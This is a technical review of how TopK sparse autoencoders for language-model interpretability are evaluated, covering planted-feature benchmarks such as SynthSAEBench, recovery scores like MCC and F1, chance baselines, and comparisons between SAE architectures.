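# Evaluating TopK sparse autoencoders: recovery of planted features, sparsity of downstream effects and explainability of activations

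## What a TopK sparse autoencoder does and why reconstruction cannot validate it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of computations inside trained networks, use SAEs to look for units of meaning that single neurons do not provide. In a TopK SAE, the experimenter fixes in advance how many directions go into each sum. Makhzani and Frey proposed this design in 2013 as the k-sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest SAE had 16 million directions for the activity of GPT-4.

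Training mainly lowers the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activity and the sum that replaces it. This error is easy to measure, but it is also easy to mistake a low value for success, because a decomposition can have a low error and still have nothing to do with how the larger network works.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. The list at one token and one layer is an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that serves as a common test subject, it has 768 entries. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding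 AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_j + \text{MLP}_j\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that represents the input token, $\text{Attn}_j$ is the output of the attention module in layer $j$, which moves information between tokens, and $\text{MLP}_j$ is the output of a module that transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

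Single entries of these vectors, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. SAE researchers explain this with two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others.

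*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A readout that takes the positive part of $h$ as the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ as the second is right except when both features are on and cancel. If each is on independently for 1% of inputs, both are on for one input in 10,000, and this readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. So superposition works when features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear, which is why an SAE has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, with few of them active at a time.

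Neither hypothesis is certain. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Even in such a case, an SAE returns a sum of directions.

### The TopK architecture

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries and let the SAE have $n$ latents. Gao and colleagues define the encoder, the decoder and the loss as

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

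The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent, which gives $n$ pre-activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its latent's decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results. The number of active latents, $L_0$, is therefore $k$ on every input.

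Suppose a made-up SAE has $d = 3$, $n = 5$, $k = 2$ and no offset. Its decoder directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and its encoder rows are the same five vectors. For the activation $x$ = (3, 2, 0.5), the pre-activations are 3.0, 0.5, 2.0, 1.6 and −1.2. TopK keeps the first and the third, so $z$ = (3, 0, 2, 0, 0) and $\hat{x}$ = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 0). The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. Keeping a third latent without retraining would add the fourth, whose direction overlaps the third's, and the error would rise to 1.53. Gao and colleagues found that the error can also rise in real SAEs. Raising $k$ slightly above its training value still lowered the error, but raising it further made the error much larger.

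The older design, which Gao and colleagues used as their baseline, uses a ReLU instead of TopK. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it would leave four latents active in the example above. To keep the code sparse, training adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, to the squared error. This penalty causes shrinkage. For a single latent with a unit-length direction and a true strength $a$, the value of $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$, which is too low even when the latent has the right direction. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by freezing the set of active latents and re-optimising only their values. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. TopK also removes the need to search for a $\lambda$ that gives the desired sparsity.

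TopK is rigid because it gives a token that carries little information as many latents as a complicated one. Gao and colleagues themselves called this "likely suboptimal". In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead kept the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, however they were distributed among the inputs. At inference, a fixed threshold estimated from training batches replaces this selection, so that the result for one input does not depend on the others in its batch. On some inputs a single latent was active, and on others more than 80 were.

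Every version can end up with dead latents, which no longer activate. Under TopK, a latent outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so receives no training signal from it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and in their experiments up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. With both measures, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

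### Why a low error is not enough

The squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. One minus this ratio is the explained variance. If the error of 0.25 in the example above were typical and the baseline error were 5, the SAE would explain 95% of the variance.

In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of optimizing this measure, an SAE with infinitely many latents and $k = 1$. Its decoder directions can fill the space so densely that every activation has its own latent, which gives perfect reconstruction with the sparsest possible code. The result is a lookup table, which they call "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Two French sentences would activate two unrelated latents, and the code would not show what the sentences share. They note in another footnote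 that, at infinite width, a TopK SAE with their starting weights is already optimal before any training.

The same pressure exists at finite widths. Adding latents makes a low error easier to reach, so Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors across widths. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues for the L1 objective. The data came from two clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of penalty weights.

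Raising $k$ can also make reconstruction error a poor guide to whether the learned features are correct. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with known feature directions, in which a toy model had compressed 22 features into 8 dimensions.

| $k$ | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 directions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |
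| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |

The SAE with the highest loss found every direction, and the one with the lowest found about one in nine. The last two rows are a slightly unfair test, because nine or thirteen directions can easily span an eight-dimensional space, which makes reconstruction nearly trivial. This objection does not apply to the row for $k = 6$. The percentages come from a toy model in a single-author preprint and should not be applied to language models, but the result is enough to show that lower error does not imply better directions.

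Squared error has another problem, even when the features are real. It weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, but the network may make little use of that variation. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an SAE trained on reconstruction devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output.

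### Downstream loss and its scale

A natural remedy is to measure how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. The experimenter replaces the activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the predictions with those of the unmodified model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. The increase in cross-entropy is the downstream loss that the SAE causes.

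An increase of, say, 0.2 means little by itself, so earlier work put it on a scale. At one end is the intact model, and at the other a model whose activation at that layer the experimenter has set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{intact}}}$$

In 2024 the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this scale, which makes it look almost lossless. But Gao and colleagues also converted the result into pretraining compute, and found that a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute would have the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted.

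The two figures are compatible. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the earlier layers have computed, so the resulting loss is enormous and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If, for illustration, the intact loss were 2 and the zeroed loss were 12, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.18. Language models improve slowly with compute, so the last 0.18 may have taken most of the training compute. Other researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero. If that baseline had a loss of 4, the same SAE would score 91%. A percentage of loss recovered therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the baseline. The compute figure is more informative, although it does not show which abilities the model has lost.

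Even on a better scale, downstream loss could not show whether the latents are the right ones. The infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ reconstructs every activation exactly, so it leaves the model's predictions unchanged and scores 100% on any scale. Downstream loss measures the combined effect of all the latents, so it can only show that a decomposition has lost something the model needs.

### Three things "faithful" can mean

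To call a decomposition faithful is to make up to three separate claims about its latents.

- **Directions.** The decoder direction of a latent matches the direction of a feature in the data or the model. The direct test is to plant known directions in synthetic data and look for them afterwards, because in a real model nobody has the true list.
- **Firing conditions.** The latent is active when the feature is present and silent when it is absent. Planted features can test this as well, provided that the experimenter compares activations and not only directions. In a real model the nearest substitute is to write a short explanation of the latent and check whether it predicts the activations. Density and kurtosis bear on the claim only weakly, since a latent can fire rarely and strongly on the wrong inputs.
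- **Effects.** Changing the latent changes the output as changing the feature would. Ablating single latents, or reading their logit effects from the weights, bears on this claim. Counting how few logits move measures whether an effect is narrow, which is not yet evidence that it is the right effect.

A latent's decoder direction can match a feature even if the latent never fires when that feature is present. In Bal's best SAE, the one with $k = 4$, this happened for two of the 22 recovered features. Each had a matching decoder direction with an absolute cosine similarity above 0.999, but the matched latent was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained the feature. This happened because, as in the two-feature example above, two features lay at opposite ends of one line, and the latent pointed towards the other feature. Absolute cosine similarity ignores the sign, so the latent counted as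 a match, but the encoder's pre-activation was negative whenever the feature appeared, so the latent stayed at zero. Ablating it on those inputs therefore changed nothing. When Bal instead forced such latents to a value of the right sign, the intended feature changed strongly and the others hardly at all.

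## How known directions are planted and their recovery scored

In a planted-feature test, the experimenter chooses a set of directions, writes a program that adds a few of them together at a time, and trains an SAE on the sums alone, in place of a language model's activations. After training, the experimenter compares the SAE's decoder directions with the planted ones, and can also check whether each latent fires on the inputs that contain its feature.

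Researchers have planted directions using data generators that vary widely in difficulty, and they have scored recovery in several ways that can give different results for the same SAE. A recovery percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how the experimenter generated the data and matched the SAE's learned directions to the planted ones.

### The basic generator

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a simple generator, in which each synthetic activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

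$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

The program builds $x$ in four steps.

1. It draws $m$ = 3,200 vectors $f_i$ of length one, uniformly from all directions in a space of $d$ = 100 dimensions. These are the planted features, and they stay the same for the whole experiment.
2. For each new activation, it decides which features fire. Each $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. With $p_i$ = 0.00625 for every feature, 20 features fire on average.
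3. It draws a magnitude $c_i$ for each feature that fires, from a log-normal distribution with a median of 1. Magnitudes are therefore always positive.
4. It multiplies each firing feature's direction by its magnitude and adds up the results.

Suppose three features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and the first and third fire with magnitudes 1.2 and 0.8. The activation is (1.2, 0, 0.8), and a perfect SAE would have one latent active at 1.2 and another at 0.8. The full-size problem is much harder because an SAE has to infer from 100 numbers which 20 or so of the 3,200 features are present. Earlier synthetic tests typically planted only about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues planted 32 per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least 32 latents per dimension.

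They also ran a second version in which some features are much rarer than others. Firing probabilities range from about 3 in a million to about 6 in 100, and an average of about 20 features are still active at once.

Since every feature fires independently, the number of active features varies between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A TopK SAE with $k$ = 20 cannot match this variation. Even if it always ranked present features above absent ones, it would activate an average of 1.8 surplus latents per input and miss equally many features, so about 9% of its firings would be wrong.

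Other generators avoid this mismatch. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, plant 16 features in 8 dimensions and select exactly three for each activation, with values drawn from a normal distribution. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler generator, which sums three of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, always with weight $1/\sqrt{3}$. A TopK SAE assumes a fixed number of active features, so these data favour it over architectures that have to learn how many latents to use.

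### Adding correlation, hierarchy and unequal frequencies

The features in a text do not fire independently. A sentence about a court case is likely to contain several legal concepts, and "golden retriever" implies "dog". Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already included correlated firing and unequal frequencies in their generator in 2022. The firing probability decayed exponentially from one feature to the next, and the generator rescaled all probabilities to keep the average number of active features constant.

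In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) instead divided 512 features in 256 dimensions into 12 groups. They describe a program that selects one group for each activation and three features within it, but they also state that each activation has 36 active features, which would fit selecting three features from every group. The discrepancy matters because features in the same group tend to fire together only in the one-group version.

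*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has the most detailed generator so far. It still sums directions but changes how the program chooses $b_i$ and $c_i$.

**Correlated firing.** For each activation, the program draws one normally distributed number $g_i$ per feature, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad b_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

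Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which sets the threshold so that feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$. For a feature that fires on 10% of inputs, the threshold is 1.28. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between the numbers. If the numbers for two features that each fire on 10% of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the features fire together on 3.2% of inputs, compared with 1% if they were independent.

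A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use $\Sigma = FF^\top + \text{diag}(\delta)$, where $F$ has only 25 columns and $\delta$ brings the diagonal up to 1. They draw the entries of $F$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The default correlations are therefore mild, typically about 0.05 in either direction. A correlation of +0.05 would raise the joint rate in the example from 1% to about 1.15%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that superposition and hierarchy have larger effects than these correlations.

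Some features are children of others in a hierarchy, and the program sets a child's magnitude to zero whenever its parent is inactive. Children of the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal, so if several would fire, the program keeps one at random. It also multiplies the child's magnitude by the ratio of the parent's current magnitude to its mean, so that a strongly active "dog" comes with a strongly active "golden retriever".

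These rules make children rarer than intended, so the program samples them more often to compensate. For example, a parent might fire on 10% of inputs and have four children that should each fire on 2%. The program first divides each child's probability by the parent's, which gives 0.2. It then multiplies by one plus the expected number of competing siblings, 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which gives a sampling rate of 0.32. Each child ends up firing on 1.97% of inputs, compared with 1.48% without the second correction.

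**Frequency.** The firing probabilities follow a power law, like word frequencies under Zipf's law, so a few features are very common and most are rare. The most frequent feature has a base probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005. Even the rarest should therefore occur about 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples.

The standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, has these settings:

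| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 768 |
| Features active per input | 34 on average |
| Mean magnitude when active | 5.0 to 4.0, depending on the feature |
| Features in hierarchies | 10,880, in 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root |
| Features outside hierarchies | 5,504 |
| Recommended SAE width | 4,096 latents |

The program also uses 100 steps of gradient descent to nudge the random directions apart, and adds a small constant offset to every activation. The resulting activations have a mean length of 28, like those at layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Training one SAE on them takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

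Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately give the SAE only a quarter as many latents as the data has features, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE trained on it has latents. An SAE this narrow can lower its squared error by mixing several features in one latent, which makes clean recovery harder. They argue that SAEs for language models are under the same pressure, and they treat it as part of the problem that a better SAE should solve.

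Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Every feature in these data is a single direction, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes, so an SAE that fails here should be unlikely to work on a real model, whose features may be less tidy. This argument is convincing only to the extent that the synthetic data are easier than real activations, and they may be harder in one respect, superposition. The paper measures superposition as the average, over all planted directions, of each direction's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other. This average is about 0.15, which they estimate is roughly the overlap that a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, and more than trillions of features would cause in a larger modern model. Nobody knows the right number of features, or the right amount of correlation and hierarchy. A failure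 on SynthSAEBench is therefore a reason to distrust an SAE method, but it does not establish how well the method works on a particular language model.

### Scoring the directions

An SAE may find the planted features in any order, so the experimenter has to decide which latent to compare with which feature. The simplest rule, which Conjecture used in 2022, takes the most similar latent for each feature. For a planted direction $f_i$ and decoder directions $w_j$, the score is

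$$\text{best cosine}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle f_i, w_j \rangle}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

A planted feature's score is its highest cosine similarity with any latent, which is 1 if some latent points in exactly the planted direction. The mean max cosine similarity is the average of these scores over all planted features. Latents that are not the best match for any feature do not affect it, so it works for an SAE of any width, but one latent can count as the match for several features.

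The average cosine can be the same whether an SAE found half of the features perfectly or all of them roughly. Many studies therefore report the share of planted features whose best cosine exceeds a threshold, which Korznikov and colleagues set at 0.8. This is not very strict, since a latent at that threshold is 37 degrees from the planted direction and has 36% of its squared length outside it. At 0.9, the angle is 26 degrees and the share outside is 19%.

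The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents a latent from counting twice. Song and colleagues took it from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, and define it for $m$ planted features and $n$ latents as

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, n)} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle f_i, w_j \rangle|}{\lVert f_i \rVert\, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings of $\min(m, n)$ pairs. With three features and three latents there are six possible matchings, which one can check by hand. For thousands, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Taking the largest cosine first and working downwards would not be enough. If the first feature has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two latents, and the second feature has 0.8 and 0.1, this shortcut pairs them at 0.9 and 0.1. The best matching has 0.8 for both.

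Dividing by the lengths makes the score independent of a decoder direction's length, which is reasonable because doubling a direction and halving its latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Taking the absolute value is harder to justify for most SAEs, because it lets latents that point the wrong way, such as Bal's two silent ones, count as matches. The best cosine used by Korznikov and colleagues keeps the sign and would have excluded them.

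The divisor $\min(m, n)$ matters whenever the number of latents differs from the number of planted features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built a perfect SAE for SynthSAEBench by hand. Its 4,096 decoder directions are the first 4,096 planted features, roughly the most frequent ones, and its encoder returns their exact activations. Its MCC is 1, although 12,288 planted features have no latent. The mean best cosine over all planted features would be only about 0.35, because the three quarters without a latent would have a best cosine of about 0.13 with an unrelated one. An MCC of 1 on SynthSAEBench therefore means that every latent matches a planted feature, though the SAE may have missed other features.

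Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score called uniqueness, which looks from the latents towards the features. For each latent $j$, let $i^*(j)$ be the planted feature with the highest absolute cosine. Uniqueness is the number of different features chosen in this way, divided by the number of latents:

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\left|\{\, i^*(j) : j = 1, \ldots, n \,\}\right|}{n}$$

If ten latents all resemble the same frequent feature, they contribute only one feature to the count.

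A small example shows how far these scores can differ. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be three perpendicular planted directions, and let an SAE have three latents. The decoder direction of latent A is $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between two features. Latent B is perpendicular to all three features, and latent C equals $f_3$. The cosines are:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
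| $f_1$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best cosines are 0.71, 0.71 and 1, with a mean of 0.80, but this mean counts latent A as the match for both $f_1$ and $f_2$. One-to-one matching assigns A to only one of them and leaves the other with latent B, at a cosine of 0, so the MCC is (0.71 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.57. A threshold of 0.9 on the best cosine counts one third of the features as recovered, while a threshold of 0.7 counts all of them, even though the SAE does not separate $f_1$ from $f_2$.

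Uniqueness is unhelpful in this case. Latent B has no best match, but in practice it would match one of the features very slightly better than the others by chance. If that feature is $f_3$, uniqueness is two thirds. If it is whichever of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is not latent A's best match, uniqueness is 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret a value of 1 as meaning that each latent tracks a different feature, but the score sets no minimum for how well a latent has to track it.

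Because of these differences, recovery figures from separate studies are rarely comparable. Shi and colleagues make this point about the two 2026 studies above, which use data from different generators. One study uses one-to-one matching, and the other uses a threshold without such matching.

### What random directions would score

In 100 dimensions, a large set of random directions nearly always contains one whose cosine similarity to a given feature is at least 0.3, so a score of 0.3 does not by itself show partial recovery. Judging a score requires knowing what an untrained SAE would score.

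For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for $d$ = 100. The best of many tries is much higher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution. The squared cosine of two random directions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and $(d-1)/2$. If $F_d$ is its distribution function, the probability that none of $n$ random latents has an absolute cosine above $t$ with a given feature is

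$$P(\text{best} \le t) = \left[F_d(t^2)\right]^{n}$$

Korznikov and colleagues use 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, where the best cosine expected by chance is about 0.35, or 0.36 ignoring the sign. A mean best cosine of 0.35 is therefore no evidence of learning in their set-up. Values above 0.8 almost never occur by chance there, so the share above 0.8 is a much safer score than the mean.

A common shortcut treats the cosines as normally distributed and estimates the best one as

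$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

For the same numbers this gives 0.40, which is too high. The expression $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ is accurate for the largest of $n$ normal draws only when $n$ is enormous, and at 3,200 it is still noticeably too high. Cosines also have slightly thinner tails than a normal distribution, since they cannot exceed 1. The approximation is still useful for showing that the chance level depends much more on the dimension than on the number of latents, which enters only through a logarithm. In 100 dimensions, a hundred times as many latents would raise the chance level from 0.35 to just 0.44.

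Chanin and Garriga-Alonso omit the factor of 2 from this approximation. For their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, the approximation gives 0.11 without the factor and 0.16 with it. They report a typical largest overlap of about 0.15, which agrees with the exact formula. This value is also an upper bound on the expected MCC of random latents on the benchmark, because one-to-one matching cannot do better than pairing every latent with the feature it overlaps most.

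Random latents can score high in small toy models. In the 8-dimensional model of Song and colleagues, the best of 16 random latents has an expected absolute cosine of 0.68 with a given feature, and about 14% of features would have a random latent with an absolute cosine above 0.8. One-to-one matching lowers the average only to about 0.6, by a rough calculation. In the same set-up, the older kind of SAE, which uses a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, reached an MCC of 0.63, which is hardly better than chance.

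### Scoring when the latents fire

All the scores so far depend only on the decoder. To test the encoder, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature $i^*(j)$. The latent fires on an input if its activation is above zero. Counting over many inputs gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

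Here $TP$ is the number of inputs where the latent fires and the feature is present, $FP$ the number where the latent fires and the feature is absent, and $FN$ the number where the latent does not fire and the feature is present. Precision is low if a latent fires too often, recall is low if it misses its feature, and $F_1$ is high only if both are high. The benchmark reports the average over all latents.

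Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which latent and feature agree, would be almost useless here. If a feature is present on one input in 1,000, a latent that never fires is 99.9% accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic classifiers, with access to the true labels, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features in SynthSAEBench. The classifiers' mean accuracy was 0.9998, while their mean $F_1$ was 0.974. A linear readout with a suitable threshold can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so a much lower $F_1$ from an SAE reflects what the SAE has learned rather than a limit of the data.

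In the three-feature example, suppose each feature is present on 100 of 1,000 inputs, independently of the others, and latent A fires whenever $f_1$ or $f_2$ is present, which happens on 190 inputs. If latent A's match is $f_1$, its recall is 100% but its precision is 100/190, or 53%, so its $F_1$ is 0.69. Latent C scores 1. Latent B scores 0 because nothing in the data points in its direction, so it never fires. The average of the three scores is 0.56.

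The $F_1$ score counts a latent as firing at any activation above zero, so a faint activation on the wrong input lowers its precision as much as a strong one. The score also doesn't measure magnitude, so a latent that fires on exactly the right inputs but at half the right strength has an $F_1$ of 1. An experimenter would therefore miss the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes unless they also compared the latent's activations with the planted magnitudes $c_i$.

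### Why a matched direction can have the wrong activations

An SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights, and nothing in its architecture forces them to agree. One of Chanin's controls shows this by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The set of directions stays the same, so the MCC does not change. But each latent now fires when one feature is present and adds the direction of another. If the experimenter matches latents to features by decoder direction, as in SynthSAEBench, the firing scores should collapse. If the experimenter matched them by when the latents fire, the firing scores would not change, and the damage would appear only in the reconstruction.

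Training would never produce a shuffled decoder, because the reconstruction error would be very high. Interference between features is a more realistic cause. Suppose an SAE for the data of Korznikov and colleagues has learned all 3,200 directions perfectly, and each encoder row equals its decoder direction. A latent's pre-activation is then the magnitude of its own feature (about 1 if present, 0 if absent) plus a small contribution from each of the roughly 20 other active features. Each contribution is a magnitude near 1 times a cosine of typical size 0.1, and their sum has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5.

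This would be tolerable for a single latent, but about 3,180 features are absent on any given input. Several dozen of them will have a pre-activation above 1 by chance and compete with the 20 features that are present. By a rough calculation, only about seven of the 20 latents that TopK keeps would belong to features that are present, even though the SAE would have a perfect MCC.

Theoretical results on superposition support this. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of nonzero features to recover every combination of them. Methods that search for the best sparse combination can do this with a width roughly proportional to that number. A TopK encoder is a linear map followed by a selection, so it cannot search this way. The logistic classifiers did so well on SynthSAEBench partly because its 768 dimensions reduce interference, which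 has a standard deviation of about 1 there, while a feature that fires has a magnitude of 4 to 5.

When one feature implies another, a latent can also have the right direction but fail to fire on some inputs where its feature is present. Researchers call this feature absorption. Suppose "dog" is present on 100 inputs and "golden retriever" is present on 20 of them. On those 20 inputs, an SAE can use one of its $k$ active latents instead of two by giving the retriever latent a direction that includes both features and leaving the dog latent inactive. The dog latent's direction still has a cosine of 1 with the planted "dog" direction, but its recall falls to 80%. Someone reading its activations would think it represented dogs other than golden retrievers.

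With a larger $k$, an SAE uses more latents per input, so its latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when those features are absent. For most of the architectures Chanin trained on SynthSAEBench, $F_1$ declined beyond a certain $L_0$ while the MCC stayed high. Selecting the SAE with the best directions could therefore yield one whose latents fire on too many inputs.

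## What planted-feature tests have found about TopK autoencoders

In the few direct comparisons, plain TopK SAEs have recovered more planted directions than other SAEs. They found almost all of the directions in one dataset, but missed more than half when some features were much rarer than others.

### Equal and unequal firing rates

Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic activations that each combine about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent stays at zero below its own learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that nested groups of latents each reconstruct the activation on their own, and common features tend to end up in the smallest group. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target $L_0$ of 20, matching the synthetic data. This favored the SAEs, because nobody knows the true values for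 a language model.

When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 planted directions, counting a direction as recovered if its best cosine similarity was above 0.8. BatchTopK recovered three directions, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although these three methods each explained about 67% of the variance.

When the features fired at unequal rates, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them belonging to frequent features. Matryoshka found a few more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

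The firing rates explain much of this. A feature contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it fires, and the rates in this experiment span more than four orders of magnitude. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. If TopK found roughly the most frequent 43%, the 1,800 or so features it missed account for little more than 1% of the variance, so assigning latents to them would barely reduce the squared error that the SAE is trained to minimize.

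Differences in feature frequency cannot explain TopK's lead, which was largest when all features were equally frequent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on active latents leaves training less room to find alternative decompositions. BatchTopK also has a hard limit, but it applies to a whole batch, so this explanation must depend on TopK limiting each input separately. TopK's lead over BatchTopK is surprising because the number of active features varies between inputs, so BatchTopK's flexibility should have helped. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that pre-activations grow with the length of the activation vector. BatchTopK would then give more latents to long activations whether or not they contained more features.

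### Whether 100 dimensions are enough

These data may be too crowded for any practical method to work out which features are present. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, has a common rule of thumb for random directions that are already known. Finding the $k$ active features among $n$, by minimizing the sum of their magnitudes, takes about

$$d \approx 2k \ln(n/k)$$

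dimensions. For $k$ = 20 and $n$ = 3,200 this gives 203, twice the number available. The rule is pessimistic here, because it suits much sparser signals and ignores the fact that all magnitudes are positive. A more exact calculation gives about 117 dimensions, which is still too many. In 100 dimensions the method would work for inputs with up to about 16 active features, and only about a fifth of the inputs have so few.

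In principle the sparse code is still unique. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so two different sets of 20 features cannot add up to the same activation. But finding the right set by brute force would mean searching about $5 \times 10^{51}$ combinations. An approximate reconstruction does not identify the set either. By a rough calculation, about $10^{32}$ other sets of 20 planted features, all with positive magnitudes, would reproduce at least 70% of the squared length of a typical activation.

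An explained variance of 0.67 is therefore easy to reach in these data, so it is not surprising that SAEs can reach it with the wrong directions. But crowding alone does not explain why three architectures failed. Learning the directions from many activations is a different problem from decoding a single activation, and TopK learned nearly all of them from the same data. Korznikov and colleagues do not report how accurately TopK's latents fired, but it probably did much worse at this than at learning the directions, because the features interfere so strongly.

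By the rule of thumb, a ratio of 32 features per dimension is easier to handle in a larger space:

| Set-up | Dimensions | Features | Active | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 203 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 420 |
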